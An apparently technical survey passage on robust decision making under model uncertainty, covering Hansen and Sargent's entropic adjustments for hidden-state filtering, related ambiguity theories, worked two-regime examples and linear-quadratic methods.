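|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 0.65 | 0.3 | 0.061 | 0.361 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.223 | 0.223 |
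| 0.351 | −0.298 | 0.474 | 0.177 |
| 0.2 | −0.6 | 0.832 | 0.232 |

The tilt subtracts (V_Good − V_Bad)/θ from the log odds. Here that is 2, which takes the log odds from 1.386 to −0.614. A "down" signal subtracts only 0.847, so the tilt changes the belief more than two "down" signals would. Doubling the stakes has the same effect on the belief as halving θ.

The worst-case belief depends on the plan. The safe action has the same payoff in both regimes, so the opponent gains nothing by moving the probability of Good from 0.8. For a bet with payoff −1 in Good and +1 in Bad, the worst-case probability of Good rises to 0.967. The agent takes the risky action because its entropic value is 0.177, compared with 0 for the safe action. Someone who believed that Good had probability 0.351, the worst-case belief for the risky action, would choose the safe one.

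When θ is large, the entropic value is close to the expected payoff minus the variance divided by 2θ. With θ = 10, this approximation gives 0.568 and the exact value is 0.567. As θ falls towards zero, the value falls towards −1, the worst payoff with positive probability.

### Doubting the signals and doubting the filter

The agent can doubt the signals, the filtered belief or both. Hansen and Sargent (2005, published 2007) apply the entropic formula separately to the signals and the belief, with a separate penalty for each.

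- T1 adjusts for doubt about the dynamics. For each regime z, it replaces the expected value of the future with −θ1 ln E[exp(−V/θ1) | z], where V is the value next period.
- T2 adjusts for doubt about the belief. It turns the values v(z) that a plan has in the different regimes into the single number −θ2 ln Σ p_z exp(−v(z)/θ2), where p_z is the filtered belief in regime z.

The agent first applies T1, which gives one number for each regime, and then T2, which reduces these to a single number. The risky action's payoff depends only on the present regime, so the calculation that gave 0.351 used T2 with θ2 = 1.

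Both affect the value of a ticket that replaces the risky action and pays +1 if the next signal is "up" and −1 if it is "down". The belief about the regime that will produce the signal is p = 0.8. The chance of "up" is then 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62, and the ticket's expected payoff is 0.24. Doubt changes the worst-case probabilities and the value as follows.

| θ1 | θ2 | "Up" in Good | "Up" in Bad | Belief in Good | "Up" overall | Value |
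|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∞ | ∞ | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.24 |
| ∞ | 1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.643 | 0.557 | 0.181 |
| 1 | ∞ | 0.24 | 0.055 | 0.80 | 0.203 | −0.196 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.24 | 0.055 | 0.681 | 0.181 | −0.232 |

Doubt about the signal lowers the ticket's value far more than doubt about the regime does. The signal determines whether the ticket pays +1 or −1, whereas learning the regime would move its expected payoff only between 0.4 and −0.4. T1 also lets the opponent choose a different distortion in each regime, as if it could see which one holds, though the agent cannot.

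With T1, the agent guards against a signal that is less reliable than it thinks. It also guards against a wrong switching probability if the modeller writes the value of the future as depending on next period's regime, because the opponent then distorts the regime's movement too. If that value depends only on what the agent can observe and on its belief, the opponent has a reason to distort only the signal. Hansen and Sargent give a recursion for each case.

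The agent uses T2 to guard against errors in its present belief, whatever their source. For example, it may have started with a poor belief or misjudged the accuracy of past signals. The agent distorts the output of a single filter, so it does not have to solve a new filtering problem for every possible error in the law of the hidden state. However, its worst-case beliefs about the hidden state at one date may be inconsistent with those at the next.

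### Doubt that fades and doubt that lasts

If only T2 is active and the regime is fixed, ambiguity vanishes, as described earlier. Once the belief has reached 0.999, T2 with θ2 = 1 lowers the ticket's value by only 0.0004. T1 with θ1 = 1 lowers it by 0.47, because someone who knows the regime can still doubt that the signal is right 70 per cent of the time in that regime.

The same happens when the hidden state is continuous. If the filtered belief is normal with mean m and variance V, and the value of the plan rises by λ per unit of the state, the worst-case belief under T2 is also normal, with the same variance and a mean of m − Vλ/θ2. Hansen and Sargent (2010) derive this formula for a continuous-time model in *Fragile beliefs and the price of uncertainty*. In the Kalman example, with λ and θ2 both equal to 1, an agent that tracks a changing state lowers its estimate by 0.304 at every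 date in the long run, while one that learns about a fixed state lowers its estimate by only 0.010 after 100 signals.

A modeller who wants caution to disappear as evidence accumulates can therefore combine T2 with a fixed state. For T2 to keep having an effect, the state must change. T1 continues to have an effect in both cases, but the modeller should use it alone only if the agent has good reason to trust its filter.

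### When the two adjustments merge

In the last row of the ticket table, T1 and T2 have the same penalty, and the value of −0.232 follows directly from the overall chance of "up":

−ln(0.62e⁻¹ + 0.38e) = −0.232.

When θ1 = θ2 = θ, the agent does not need to know how 0.62 divides between the regimes, because the exponential in T2 cancels the logarithm in T1, and exp(−T1[V](z)/θ) equals E[exp(−V/θ) | z]. Averaging this over the regimes gives E[exp(−V/θ)] under the ordinary forecast of the signal, so the two adjustments become one.

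This simplification works only if payoffs do not depend directly on the hidden state. If they do, as with the risky action, equal penalties still give a single adjustment. But that adjustment applies to the joint distribution of the regime and the signal, so the regime stays in the calculation.

Hansen and Miao (2018), in *Aversion to ambiguity and model misspecification in dynamic stochastic environments*, reach the same result by splitting relative entropy. The relative entropy of a joint distribution over an unknown parameter and an outcome is the sum of two terms:

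- the relative entropy of the belief about the parameter;
- the relative entropy of the outcome given the parameter, averaged over the parameter.

If the opponent faces the same penalty for both distortions and the agent cares only about the outcome, the opponent distorts the forecast of the outcome but not the belief about the parameter given the outcome. In the ticket example, an "up" would raise the belief in Good to 0.903 under both models, from 0.8 under the approximating model and from 0.681 under the worst-case model in the last row.

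When the penalties are unequal, the agent cares how the uncertainty is divided. For example, a second ticket could be written on a machine that, under the approximating model, reads "up" with probability 0.62 in both regimes. An agent with θ1 infinite and θ2 = 1 values the machine's ticket at 0.24 and the original at 0.181, because only the original depends on the belief the agent distrusts. An agent with θ1 = 1 and θ2 infinite values the machine's ticket at −0.232 and the original at −0.196.

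### Other models of doubt

Several other theories describe agents that doubt their probabilities. Strzalecki (2013) writes many of them in a common form, in which today's value is today's payoff plus β times a certainty equivalent of tomorrow's value, the sure amount that the agent regards as equally good. The theories differ in how they compute the certainty equivalent.

**Sets of priors.** In 2003, Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider extended Gilboa and Schmeidler's max-min rule to many periods. The agent updates every model in its set by Bayes' rule. If the regime is fixed and the set of beliefs in Good again runs from 0.4 to 0.6, an "up" shifts that range to 0.609 to 0.778 and raises the risky action's score from −0.2 to 0.217. The set becomes narrower in probability, but its width in log odds stays the same.

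Updating each prior separately can make the agent reverse its plans. Suppose it can bet on Good after "up" and on Bad after "down", winning or losing 1 each time. The bet wins whenever the signal is right, so its expected payoff is 0.4 under every prior in the set. Before the signal, the agent prefers this plan to a sure 0.3. After "up", however, it values the bet on Good at 0.217, using its lowest belief in Good, 0.609. After "down", it also values the bet on Bad at 0.217, using its highest belief in Good, 0.391, so it prefers the sure 0.3 after either signal.

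Epstein and Schneider remedy this by requiring the set to be "rectangular", meaning that it must contain every combination of the forecasts of the next signal and the beliefs after each signal that its models give. Here the enlarged set includes a model in which the belief starts at 0.5 and becomes 0.609 after "up" or 0.391 after "down". In that model the signal is right only 61 per cent of the time. The plan is then worth 0.217 at the outset too, and the reversal disappears. But the agent now doubts the signal's accuracy, although it originally doubted only the regime. In a 2007 paper on learning, Epstein and Schneider also let the agent discard models under which the data it has seen would have been too improbable.

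Hansen and Sargent express this approach in their own framework by replacing the fixed penalties with a limit on relative entropy in each period. The opponent still tilts probabilities exponentially, but the θ implied by the limit changes with the belief. For the risky action with a limit of 0.1, the implied θ is 2.08 when p = 0.8 and 1.45 when p = 0.95.

**Smooth ambiguity.** In *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity* (Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji, 2005), the agent has a single belief over the probability models it considers relevant. It computes a plan's expected utility under each model, applies an increasing function φ to each result, and averages the transformed values, weighted by its belief. If φ is concave, the agent dislikes plans whose expected utility varies across models. The theory thus separates ambiguity, which lies in the agent's belief, from the agent's attitude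 to ambiguity, which lies in φ. *Recursive smooth ambiguity preferences* (Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji, 2009) extends the theory to decisions over time. The extension keeps this separation, is recursive and is dynamically consistent, so the agent does not reverse its plans.

If each regime counts as a model and φ(x) = −exp(−x/θ2), the certainty equivalent is exactly T2. With φ(x) = ln(2 + x) instead, the risky action at p = 0.8 is worth 0.408, and aversion to ambiguity accounts for a reduction of 0.192. If the agent also receives a sure 10, the reduction falls to 0.027. With the exponential φ and θ2 = 1, the reduction is 0.423 in both cases, because adding a constant to every payoff adds the same constant to the entropic value.

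Epstein (2010) describes three Ellsberg-style thought experiments and argues that the first poses a problem for the axioms on which Klibanoff and colleagues base the smooth model. Beliefs are also harder to separate from attitudes when preferences depend on past events, which can change both what an agent expects and what it wants. Haskell (2026), in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, gives conditions under which one summary of the past can represent the agent's beliefs and another its tastes.

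Hansen and Miao combine an adjustment for risk, or for doubt about the outcome given the parameter, with a smooth-ambiguity adjustment for the belief about the parameter. Bayes' rule updates the belief. They are mainly concerned with what happens when a modeller changes the length of a period. Suppose the belief stays at 0.8 and one period is split into 100 short ones, in each of which the risky action pays +0.01 or −0.01. If θ2 stays at 1, doubt lowers the total value by only 0.0032, compared with 0.423 for the single period. This happens because the opponent's gain from a given change in the belief shrinks with the length of the period, while the entropy penalty for the change does not. Hansen and Miao therefore make θ2, the penalty on the belief, proportional to the length of the period. With θ2 = 0.01, the 100 short periods are together worth 0.177, the same as the single period.

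Random shocks do not cause this problem. Their variance and the adjustment for risk are both proportional to the length of the period, so the modeller can use the same risk parameter for periods of any length. As the aversion to ambiguity in Hansen and Miao's model grows without limit, the adjustment for ambiguity approaches the minimum over the possible parameter values, as in a model with a set of priors.

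The table compares the theories for a plan whose value is v(z) in regime z.

| Model | Certainty equivalent | What Bayes' rule updates |
|---|---|---|
| Full trust | Σ p_z v(z) | One belief |
| T2 | −θ2 ln Σ p_z exp(−v(z)/θ2) | One belief, which the opponent tilts afresh each period |
| Set of priors | Lowest Σ p_z v(z) over the set | Every belief in the set |
| Smooth ambiguity | φ⁻¹(Σ p_z φ(v(z))) | One belief |
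| Hansen and Miao | As T2, with θ2 proportional to the length of the period and v(z) already adjusted for risk | One belief |

### Axioms for multiplier preferences

Multiplier preferences measure the distance between two distributions by relative entropy, which is one of many possible measures, so using it needs some justification. Strzalecki provides one by working out which patterns of choice the formula implies.

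He starts from variational preferences, a broader class that Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini introduced in 2006. An agent with these preferences ranks plans by the minimum over p̃ of expected utility plus a penalty c(p̃), where c can be almost any convex function. Max-min preferences are the special case where the penalty is zero inside the set and infinite outside it. The axioms for the class require, among other things, that the agent can rank all plans, prefers a plan that is better in every state, and never dislikes mixing two plans it finds equally good.

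Strzalecki adds one more axiom, Savage's sure-thing principle. If two plans pay the same whenever an event does not occur, the choice between them should not depend on that common payment. He proves that, when at least three separate events matter to the agent, the variational preferences that satisfy this principle are exactly the multiplier preferences. The two-regime example has too few events if only the regime matters, but enough if plans can also depend on the signal.

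In the proof, the sure-thing principle implies that the agent ranks plans by an average of φ(utility) for some function φ. The variational axioms imply that adding the same amount of utility to every outcome of two plans never changes their order. The only functions φ that meet both conditions are straight lines, which give expected utility, and negative exponentials, which give the entropic value. A modeller who replaces relative entropy with another measure of distance must therefore give up this form of the sure-thing principle.

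### Doubt or risk aversion

The exponential form also makes it hard again to tell doubt from risk aversion. An agent that fully trusts the belief 0.8 and has the utility function −exp(−x) would pay up to 0.177 for the risky action, as would the doubting agent with θ = 1. The two agents rank every bet on the regime the same way. If their choices never differ, the theory of doubt may only be risk aversion under another name.

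The economist Thomas Tallarini made this a practical question with his work on asset prices in 2000, and QuantEcon's *Doubts or Variability?* reconstructs his calculation. Shares earn much more than safe bonds. The standard model can explain the gap only if investors are very risk-averse, but that much risk aversion implies the wrong interest rate. Tallarini matched both the gap and the interest rate with a recursive preference, which separates risk aversion from the willingness to shift consumption over time. He needed a coefficient of relative risk aversion of about 50 if consumption follows a random walk, and about 75 if it fluctuates around a trend. Robert Lucas objected that nobody had found values of 50 or 100 in people's portfolios, insurance choices or wages.

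Tallarini's agent values a consumption plan by the recursion

U_t = c_t − βθ ln E_t[exp(−U_{t+1}/θ)],

where c_t is the logarithm of consumption and θ = 1/[(1 − β)(γ − 1)] for a risk-aversion coefficient γ. By the duality, an agent with logarithmic utility and a penalty θ on relative entropy has the same recursion. With a quarterly β of 0.995, a γ of 50 corresponds to a θ of about 4.1, and a γ of 75 to about 2.7. The two agents rank all consumption plans identically, so data on consumption and asset prices cannot distinguish them.

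Barillas, Hansen and Sargent (2009), in *Doubts or Variability?*, accept the equivalence and use it to reinterpret Tallarini's parameter as a measure of doubt. They judge its size by how hard the feared model would be to detect in data. On this reading, asset prices show how much people would gain from having their doubts about the model removed, rather than how much they would gain from smoother consumption, which was the question Lucas had studied.

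Strzalecki points out that adding lotteries with known odds to bets on uncertain events can separate the two readings, because the opponent cannot change known odds. Bets on uncertain events alone cannot separate them. His method uses Ellsberg's urns. The amount a person would accept in place of a bet on the urn with 50 red and 50 black balls shows their risk aversion, and the amount they would accept in place of a bet on the urn with unknown contents then shows θ. For example, if a person is neutral towards known risks and has a θ of 100 dollars, a $100 bet is worth $50 with the known urn and about $38 with the unknown one. An agent that was only risk-averse would value both bets equally.

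Separate penalties allow a further test that does not need known odds. The original ticket and the machine's ticket both pay +1 with probability 0.62 under the approximating model. An agent that trusts this model and cares only about the final payoff is indifferent between them, however risk-averse it is, and so is an agent that doubts the model and has θ1 = θ2. A strict preference for one ticket would be inconsistent with either kind of agent.

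Asset prices could show the same thing. In a model with ordinary Bayesian learning, they depend only on the forecast of future signals, so the modeller could drop the hidden state and assume the forecast from the start. In their 2010 paper, Hansen and Sargent show that this is no longer possible when the consumer doubts the separate parts of the forecast. Their consumer does not know which of two models of consumption growth is right. In one, changes in growth are short-lived, and in the other they persist. The two fit American data from 1948 to 2009 so similarly that the data cannot settle the matter. Doubt then adds three amounts to the reward that investors demand for bearing risk:

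- Doubt about the dynamics, with penalty θ1, adds a constant amount.
- Doubt about the hidden growth rate within each model, with penalty θ2, adds an amount that depends on the filter's variance, and so changes over time only while that variance does. With a stationary Kalman filter it is constant too.
- Doubt about which model is right, also with penalty θ2, adds an amount that depends on the history of signals.

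The last amount arises because T2 multiplies each model's probability by exp(−U/θ2), where U is the consumer's utility under that model, which moves weight towards the model with lower utility. In their application this is the model with persistent growth, and the reward for bearing risk rises in bad times. A constant coefficient of risk aversion, applied to Tallarini's two consumption processes, cannot produce this variation. Prices are only indirect evidence, though, because other models also generate a reward that rises in bad times.

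Separate penalties rule out a single attitude to risk but do not prove that the agent has doubts. As Hansen and Sargent's earlier paper acknowledges, T1 can also describe an agent with no doubts and a stronger aversion to risk, and T2 an agent that trusts its belief but dislikes uncertainty about the hidden state more than other risk. *Identification of smooth ambiguity* gives conditions under which a person's demand for consumption and assets reveals risk attitudes, ambiguity attitudes and beliefs separately in a two-period model. Even with such data, choices cannot be used to tell which description is right, because T2 and exponential smooth ambiguity assign the same value to every plan.

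The descriptions do lead to different ways of setting θ when the agent faces a new problem. A modeller who regards θ as a taste would keep it unchanged, while one who regards it as doubt would reset it according to how well past data support the new model.

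## Computing robust beliefs and actions

Once the modeller has chosen θ1 and θ2, the agent can compute its plan by dynamic programming. In Hansen and Sargent's method, the state of the problem is still the filtered belief, and doubt changes only the two averages inside the Bellman equation. In each period the agent takes these steps:

1. It updates p by Bayes' rule, exactly as an agent that trusted the model would.
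2. For each regime, it values the future with T1, where a trusting agent would average over the next signal.
3. For each action, it adds the payoff in each regime and applies T2, where a trusting agent would average over the regimes.
4. It takes the action with the highest result.

### A single choice

Suppose the agent chooses only once. T1 then has no future to adjust, so only T2 matters, and θ stands for θ2. The safe action is worth 0. The risky action is worth −θ ln[p exp(−1/θ) + (1 − p) exp(1/θ)], which is at least 0 when the expression in square brackets is at most 1. Writing x for exp(1/θ), the condition is p/x + (1 − p)x ≤ 1. This rearranges to p ≥ x/(1 + x), or

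p ≥ 1/(1 + exp(−1/θ)).

In log odds, the cutoff is simply 1/θ. The last column of the table assumes a fixed regime and a starting belief of 0.5.

| θ | Lowest belief at which the agent takes the risky action | Surplus of "ups" over "downs" needed to prefer it |
|---|---|---|
| ∞ | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.622 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.881 | 3 |
| 0.25 | 0.982 | 5 |

If the regime switches with probability 0.1, repeated "up" signals cannot raise the belief above 0.924. When θ is below about 0.4, the cutoff exceeds 0.924, so the agent never takes the risky action.

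The cutoff is abrupt because the agent must take all of the risky action or none of it. If it could instead choose a stake s between 0 and 1, which pays +s in Good and −s in Bad, the best stake would be θ/2 times the log odds of p, capped at 1. At p = 0.8 and θ = 1, the best stake is 0.69 and has an entropic value of 0.223, compared with 0.177 for the full risky action.

Letting the agent choose a stake also removes a puzzle about the worst-case belief. With an all-or-nothing choice, the agent takes the risky action at p = 0.8, although someone who held its worst-case belief of 0.351 would refuse. When the agent chooses a stake of 0.69, the worst-case belief is 0.5, and someone with that belief is indifferent between all stakes, including 0.69. The order of moves then makes no difference, because an opponent that chose the belief before the agent chose a stake would also pick 0.5, and the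 value would again be 0.223.

Bäuerle and Rieder (2019), in *Markov Decision Processes under Ambiguity*, prove a general version for problems with many dates and an unknown fixed parameter. They apply the entropic penalty once, to the way a plan's expected cost varies with the parameter, and they allow randomised plans. Taking the risky action with probability 0.69 has the same expected payoff in each regime as a stake of 0.69. They show that the order of minimising and maximising can be swapped, so the best robust plan is also a best plan for an ordinary Bayesian with a more pessimistic starting belief. That belief may not identify the plan, however. In the example it is 0.5, at which a Bayesian is indifferent between 0.69 and any other stake.

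### Two recursions for repeated choices

Hansen and Sargent give two recursions for a repeated problem. In one, the value of the future depends only on the agent's next belief, p′, while in the other it also depends on the next regime, z′. In both, u(a, z) is the payoff of action a in regime z.

The belief-only recursion is

W(p) = max over a of T2[u(a, z) + T1[βW(p′)]].

It covers errors in the signal's probabilities and, through T2, errors in the present belief.

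The hidden-state recursion keeps a separate value V(p, z) for each regime, although the agent cannot see which one holds. The agent chooses the action a that maximises

T2[u(a, z) + T1[βV(p′, z′)]],

and the modeller then records, for that action,

V(p, z) = u(a, z) + T1[βV(p′, z′)].

The second formula omits T2, which would merge the two regimes into one number. Because V depends on z′, this recursion also accounts for possible errors in the switching probability.

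The two recursions lead to the same decisions if the agent trusts its model, because averaging over regimes and signals in stages gives the same answer as averaging all at once. The decisions can be very different if the agent doubts its model. The table gives the lowest belief at which the agent takes the risky action in an example with two dates, a switching probability of 0.1, θ1 = θ2 = 1 and no discounting.

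| | First date | Last date |
|---|---|---|
| Full trust | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Belief-only recursion | 0.750 | 0.731 |
| Hidden-state recursion | 0.855 | 0.731 |

The agent is more cautious at the first date, even though its action affects neither the regime nor the signals. Let c(Good) and c(Bad) be the values that T1 gives the future in each regime. Comparing the two actions under T2 shows that the risky one is better when the log odds of p are at least

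[1 + c(Good) − c(Bad)]/θ2.

In the belief-only recursion at p = 0.75, the next belief is 0.845 after "up" and 0.5 after "down", so the agent will take the risky action only after "up", when it is worth 0.311. An "up" has probability 0.66 if the present regime is Good and 0.34 if it is Bad. Applying T1 gives c(Good) = 0.194 and c(Bad) = 0.095. The cutoff in log odds is therefore 1.099, which corresponds to a belief of 0.750. The agent's future is already better in Good than in Bad, and taking the risky action today widens that gap. The wider gap does not matter to an agent that trusts its model, but T2 penalises it.

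The gap is much larger in the hidden-state recursion, where c(Good) = 0.426 and c(Bad) = −0.350, because V(p′, z′) includes a possible loss from tomorrow's risky action in the regime where it would occur. The opponent also uses its extra freedom to raise the probability of a switch from Good to Bad, from 0.1 to 0.232 at p = 0.75. In the belief-only recursion, that probability rises only to 0.112, as a by-product of making "down" more likely.

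### Solving the problem on a grid

With two regimes, a short program can solve the belief-only recursion over an endless horizon:

1. Lay a grid over the possible beliefs, such as 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1, and set W to 0 at every point.
2. At each point, compute the next belief after "up" and after "down", and the probability of each signal in each regime. The program does this only once, because the filter does not depend on θ or on W.
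3. Read W at the next beliefs, interpolating between grid points, and use T1 to compute c(Good) and c(Bad).
4. Apply T2 to each action. The higher result is the new W at that point.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until W stops changing.

Each round multiplies the largest error in W by at most β. This follows from two properties that the entropic adjustments share with ordinary averages: adding a constant k to W everywhere adds βk to the result of the round, and raising W at any belief never lowers that result. At β = 0.95, about 270 rounds reduce the initial error a millionfold.

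The hidden-state recursion lacks the second property. Raising V at some beliefs can change the action chosen under T2, and the new action may be worse in one of the two regimes. The usual guarantee of convergence then fails, so it is safer to work backwards from a fixed last date.

The most serious failure occurs when θ is too small and payoffs are unbounded, because the entropic value can then be minus infinity. This cannot happen in the two-regime example, where payoffs are bounded and the value always lies between the best and worst possible totals. It can happen with a visible state that follows X′ = 0.9X + noise, with noise variance 0.19, and a payoff of −X²/2 at each date. If the problem has only one more date, the value is finite for any θ above 0.19. With a lower θ, the opponent can lower the value without limit by spreading out the distribution of X′, because the agent's expected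 loss grows faster than the opponent's penalty.

The smallest θ that keeps the value finite, which control engineers call the breakdown point, rises as dates are added. With β = 0.95 and θ = 5, the value is finite for a problem with 15 dates and minus infinity for one with 16. An infinite-horizon problem requires θ of at least about 12, so a program that iterates with a lower θ can appear to work for many rounds before it breaks down. With a hidden state the two penalties interact, because a lower θ1 makes the future value more sharply curved, which can raise the smallest θ2 that keeps the value finite.

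If θ = 0.01 and the value is −10, the program has to compute exp(1000), which is too large for ordinary computer arithmetic. Subtracting the lowest value before exponentiating and adding it back after taking the logarithm avoids this. The grid also grows quickly with the number of regimes. At 100 points per dimension, two regimes need 100 points and four need about a million.

### Penalising the total payoff

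Control engineers usually follow Jacobson and apply the exponential once, to the total payoff. They rank plans by −θ ln E[exp(−total/θ)]. Matthew James, John Baras and Robert Elliott solved such problems with hidden states in 1994. Baras and James (1997), in *Robust and Risk-Sensitive Output Feedback Control for Finite State Machines*, applied the method to hidden Markov models.

The ordinary filtered belief is no longer an adequate summary of the past. The agent instead carries a weight w_i for each regime i. After action a and signal y, the weights become

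w′_j = R_j(y) Σ_i w_i exp(−u_i(a)/θ) P_ij,

where P_ij and R_j(y) are the switching and signal probabilities from the ordinary filter, and u_i(a) is the payoff of the action in regime i. Without the exponential factor, this is the ordinary filter before rescaling. With the factor, a regime gains weight if the agent would have done badly in it. Adding up the final weights over all regimes and all possible signal sequences gives E[exp(−total/θ)]. The agent can always compute its own weights, so this is now a problem with a visible state, and ordinary dynamic programming solves it.

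Suppose the regime is fixed, θ = 1 and p = 0.8, and the agent takes the risky action. The rescaled weights give a weighted belief of 0.351, the same as the worst-case belief for this action. An "up" then raises it to 0.558. If the next choice is the last, the agent declines the risky action, since 0.558 is below the cutoff of 0.731. Had it taken the safe action first and then seen the same "up", it would have the same evidence about the regime, but its weighted belief would equal the ordinary one, 0.903, and it would take the risky action.

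Past payoffs matter because the agent has not seen them and they are correlated with the hidden regime. If the regime is Bad, an agent that has taken the risky action once has already lost 1, and taking it again would bring the loss to 2. The exponential weights the second loss much more heavily than the first. Each risky action lowers the log odds of the weighted belief by 2/θ. With a fixed regime and θ = 1, the agent at the last date needs an ordinary belief of 0.731 to take the risky action for the first time, 0.953 for the second and 0.993 for the third.

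Past payoffs drop out if they do not depend on the hidden state, because the factor exp(−u/θ) is then the same for every regime and rescaling removes it.

In the two-date example with switching, this agent takes the risky action at the first date if its belief is at least 0.820, compared with 0.855 under the hidden-state recursion. The reason is clearest at a belief of 0.84, where the plans compare as follows:

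| Plan | Entropic value of the total payoff |
|---|---|
| Risky now, safe later | 0.296 |
| Safe now, risky later after "up" | 0.254 |
| Risky now, risky later after "up" | 0.199 |

The agent that carries weights can follow the first plan, because after a risky action its weighted belief is too low for it to take another. Under the hidden-state recursion, the agent chooses again at the second date using the ordinary belief, and after an "up" it would repeat the risky action. At the first date it therefore compares 0.254 with 0.199 and takes the safe action.

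Bäuerle and Rieder (2015), in *Partially Observable Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, extend the method to any continuous, increasing function of the total cost. The state is then the joint distribution of the hidden state and the cost so far. To update it, the agent moves each possible pair to its new hidden state, adds the new cost to the old total and reweights by the probability of the signal. This state can grow large. After ten risky actions in a switching regime, the total payoff can take 11 values, so the agent must track 22 probabilities instead of the ordinary filter's two.

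Two special cases are simpler. If costs do not depend on the hidden state, the agent knows its total cost and needs only that and the ordinary filter. If the function is exponential, the joint distribution reduces to the weighted belief. Earlier work derived the weighted belief by changing the probability measure so that signals became noise independent of the state, but Bäuerle and Rieder show that the change of measure is unnecessary. With discounting, the rule also depends on the date, because a cost n periods away carries the factor βⁿ inside the exponential. This is one way to see why this agent's doubts can fade.

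Baras and James also use their method to get guarantees without probabilities. They start with a machine that moves deterministically unless a disturbance interferes, and they assign a size to each disturbance. Whatever the disturbances are, the controller must keep the total cost below γ times their total size, plus an allowance for an unknown starting state. The number γ plays the same role as θ. To solve the problem, they make each disturbance random, with a probability that falls exponentially with its size, and let the noise shrink to zero. The sums in the weight update then become maxima. The controller keeps one score for each hidden state instead of a belief. The score is the largest possible value of the cost incurred on the way to that state minus γ times the size of the disturbances needed to explain the signals.

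### Worst-case beliefs that change their story

An agent that uses the hidden-state or belief-only recursion faces a new opponent at each date, and these opponents may disagree. Suppose the regime is fixed, two dates remain, θ1 = θ2 = 1 and there is no discounting. The agent's belief in Good is 0.96, high enough that the risky action is optimal under the hidden-state recursion at both dates, whatever the signal.

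The opponent at the first date considers both payoffs, a total of +2 in Good or −2 in Bad, and tilts the belief down to 0.305. By Bayes' rule, an "up" would raise that belief to 0.506. But the opponent at the second date starts from the ordinary filter's belief after an "up", 0.982, considers only the remaining payoff, and tilts the belief down to 0.883. The agent therefore has two worst-case beliefs about the regime after an "up", 0.506 from the first date's calculation and 0.883 from the second's.

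Discounting causes the same kind of conflict. Suppose the only payoff comes two periods from now, when the regime becomes public and the agent receives +1 in Good or −1 in Bad. With β = 0.9, today's opponent multiplies that payoff by 0.81, and tomorrow's opponent multiplies it by 0.9. If the belief today is 0.8 and the next signal is "up", today's worst-case model implies a belief of 0.649 tomorrow, while tomorrow's opponent chooses 0.607. With β = 1, both would be 0.558.

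Hansen and Sargent trace the conflict to the different orientations of the two adjustments. T1 looks forward to future payoffs, while T2 concerns an estimate based on past signals. Beliefs are consistent if tomorrow's worst-case belief is the one that Bayes' rule produces from today's worst-case model. The recursions meet this condition when three things hold together:

- θ1 and θ2 are equal;
- there is no discounting;
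- payoffs do not depend directly on the hidden state.

The worst-case probabilities of signals do not have this problem. At each date, the opponents' choices imply one probability for the next signal, given the signals so far. No other date gives a competing probability for that signal, so the modeller can multiply these one-step probabilities into a single coherent model of the whole series. If payoffs depend only on things the agent can observe, this model covers every event that affects its decisions. Hansen and Sargent point out that standard asset pricing methods therefore still apply, since traders can only write contracts on what they observe.

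The agent's decisions are consistent over time even though its beliefs are not. Each date's plan takes later decisions as given, so the agent never wants to depart from a plan it made earlier. For a modeller interested in the hidden state itself, though, the worst-case belief at each date is best read as a stress test of that date's decision, and the beliefs at different dates do not together describe one alternative world.

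Consistency requires a single opponent that chooses one model at the outset and keeps to it. Hansen and Sargent (2010), in *Robust Estimation and Control under Commitment*, study this game, which has a convenient recursive solution if the entropy penalty is not discounted. The agent then summarises past signals with a distorted filter, which serves the same purpose as the weighted belief in the control literature. In linear-quadratic problems whose payoffs do not depend on the hidden state, the distorted filter equals the ordinary one. But the agent's doubts fade over time when payoffs are discounted. To make doubt last, Hansen and Sargent discount entropy at the same rate as payoffs and accept that beliefs about the hidden state become inconsistent.

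### Linear-quadratic problems

Grids become impractical when the hidden state has several continuous components, as in most macroeconomic models. If the dynamics are linear, the noise is normal and the payoffs are quadratic, the agent can solve the problem with matrix algebra. The filter is then the Kalman filter, the value is a quadratic function of the state, and the best action is a linear function of the filter's mean and the agent's observations.

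The method uses a form of certainty equivalence. The modeller can find the mean of the worst-case shock by removing the randomness and letting the opponent shift the shock by v, with a penalty of θv²/2. For example, suppose the state follows X′ = 0.9X + noise, with noise variance 0.19, and next period's payoff is −X′²/2. At θ = 1, the worst-case mean of X′ is 1.11X, so the state tends to move away from zero instead of shrinking towards it. A separate formula gives a worst-case noise variance of 0.235.

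For the full problem, Hansen and Sargent first compute the filter's variance forward in time, which is possible because the variance does not depend on the signals. They then compute the value function backward in time. At each date, they solve one set of linear equations for the action, the shift in the mean of the hidden state and the shift in the mean of the shock.

*Robust hidden Markov LQG problems* (Hansen, Mayer and Sargent, 2010) compares four linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) games of this kind. The games differ in what the future value depends on and in how they discount entropy. Hansen and Sargent had already worked through Games I to III in their 2005 paper.

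| Game | Future value depends on | Penalties | Worst-case beliefs about the hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Observed state, filter and hidden state | θ1 and θ2 may differ | Inconsistent over time |
| II | Observed state and filter | θ1 and θ2 may differ | Inconsistent over time |
| III | Observed state and filter; payoffs must not depend on the hidden state | θ1 = θ2 | Inconsistent over time |
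| IV | One opponent commits to a model at the outset | One θ | Consistent |

Games I and II are the linear-quadratic versions of the hidden-state and belief-only recursions. Game III is the simplest to compute. In it, the modeller can merge the filter error and the new shock into one combined shock, and solve the problem as if the state were observed. All four games give consistent worst-case distributions for the signals. Game I suits a modeller with doubts about how the hidden state moves, and Game II suits one with doubts about the signals.

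Recent work in control engineering replaces the penalty with hard limits. *Distributionally Robust LQG with Kullback-Leibler Ambiguity Sets* (Fochesato, Falconi and colleagues, 2025) places a separate limit on the relative entropy, also called Kullback-Leibler divergence, of each noise term at each date. The opponent may choose any distributions within these limits, normal or not, as long as the noise terms have mean zero and are independent of one another. Fochesato and colleagues prove that a linear rule is still optimal and that the worst-case noise is normal.

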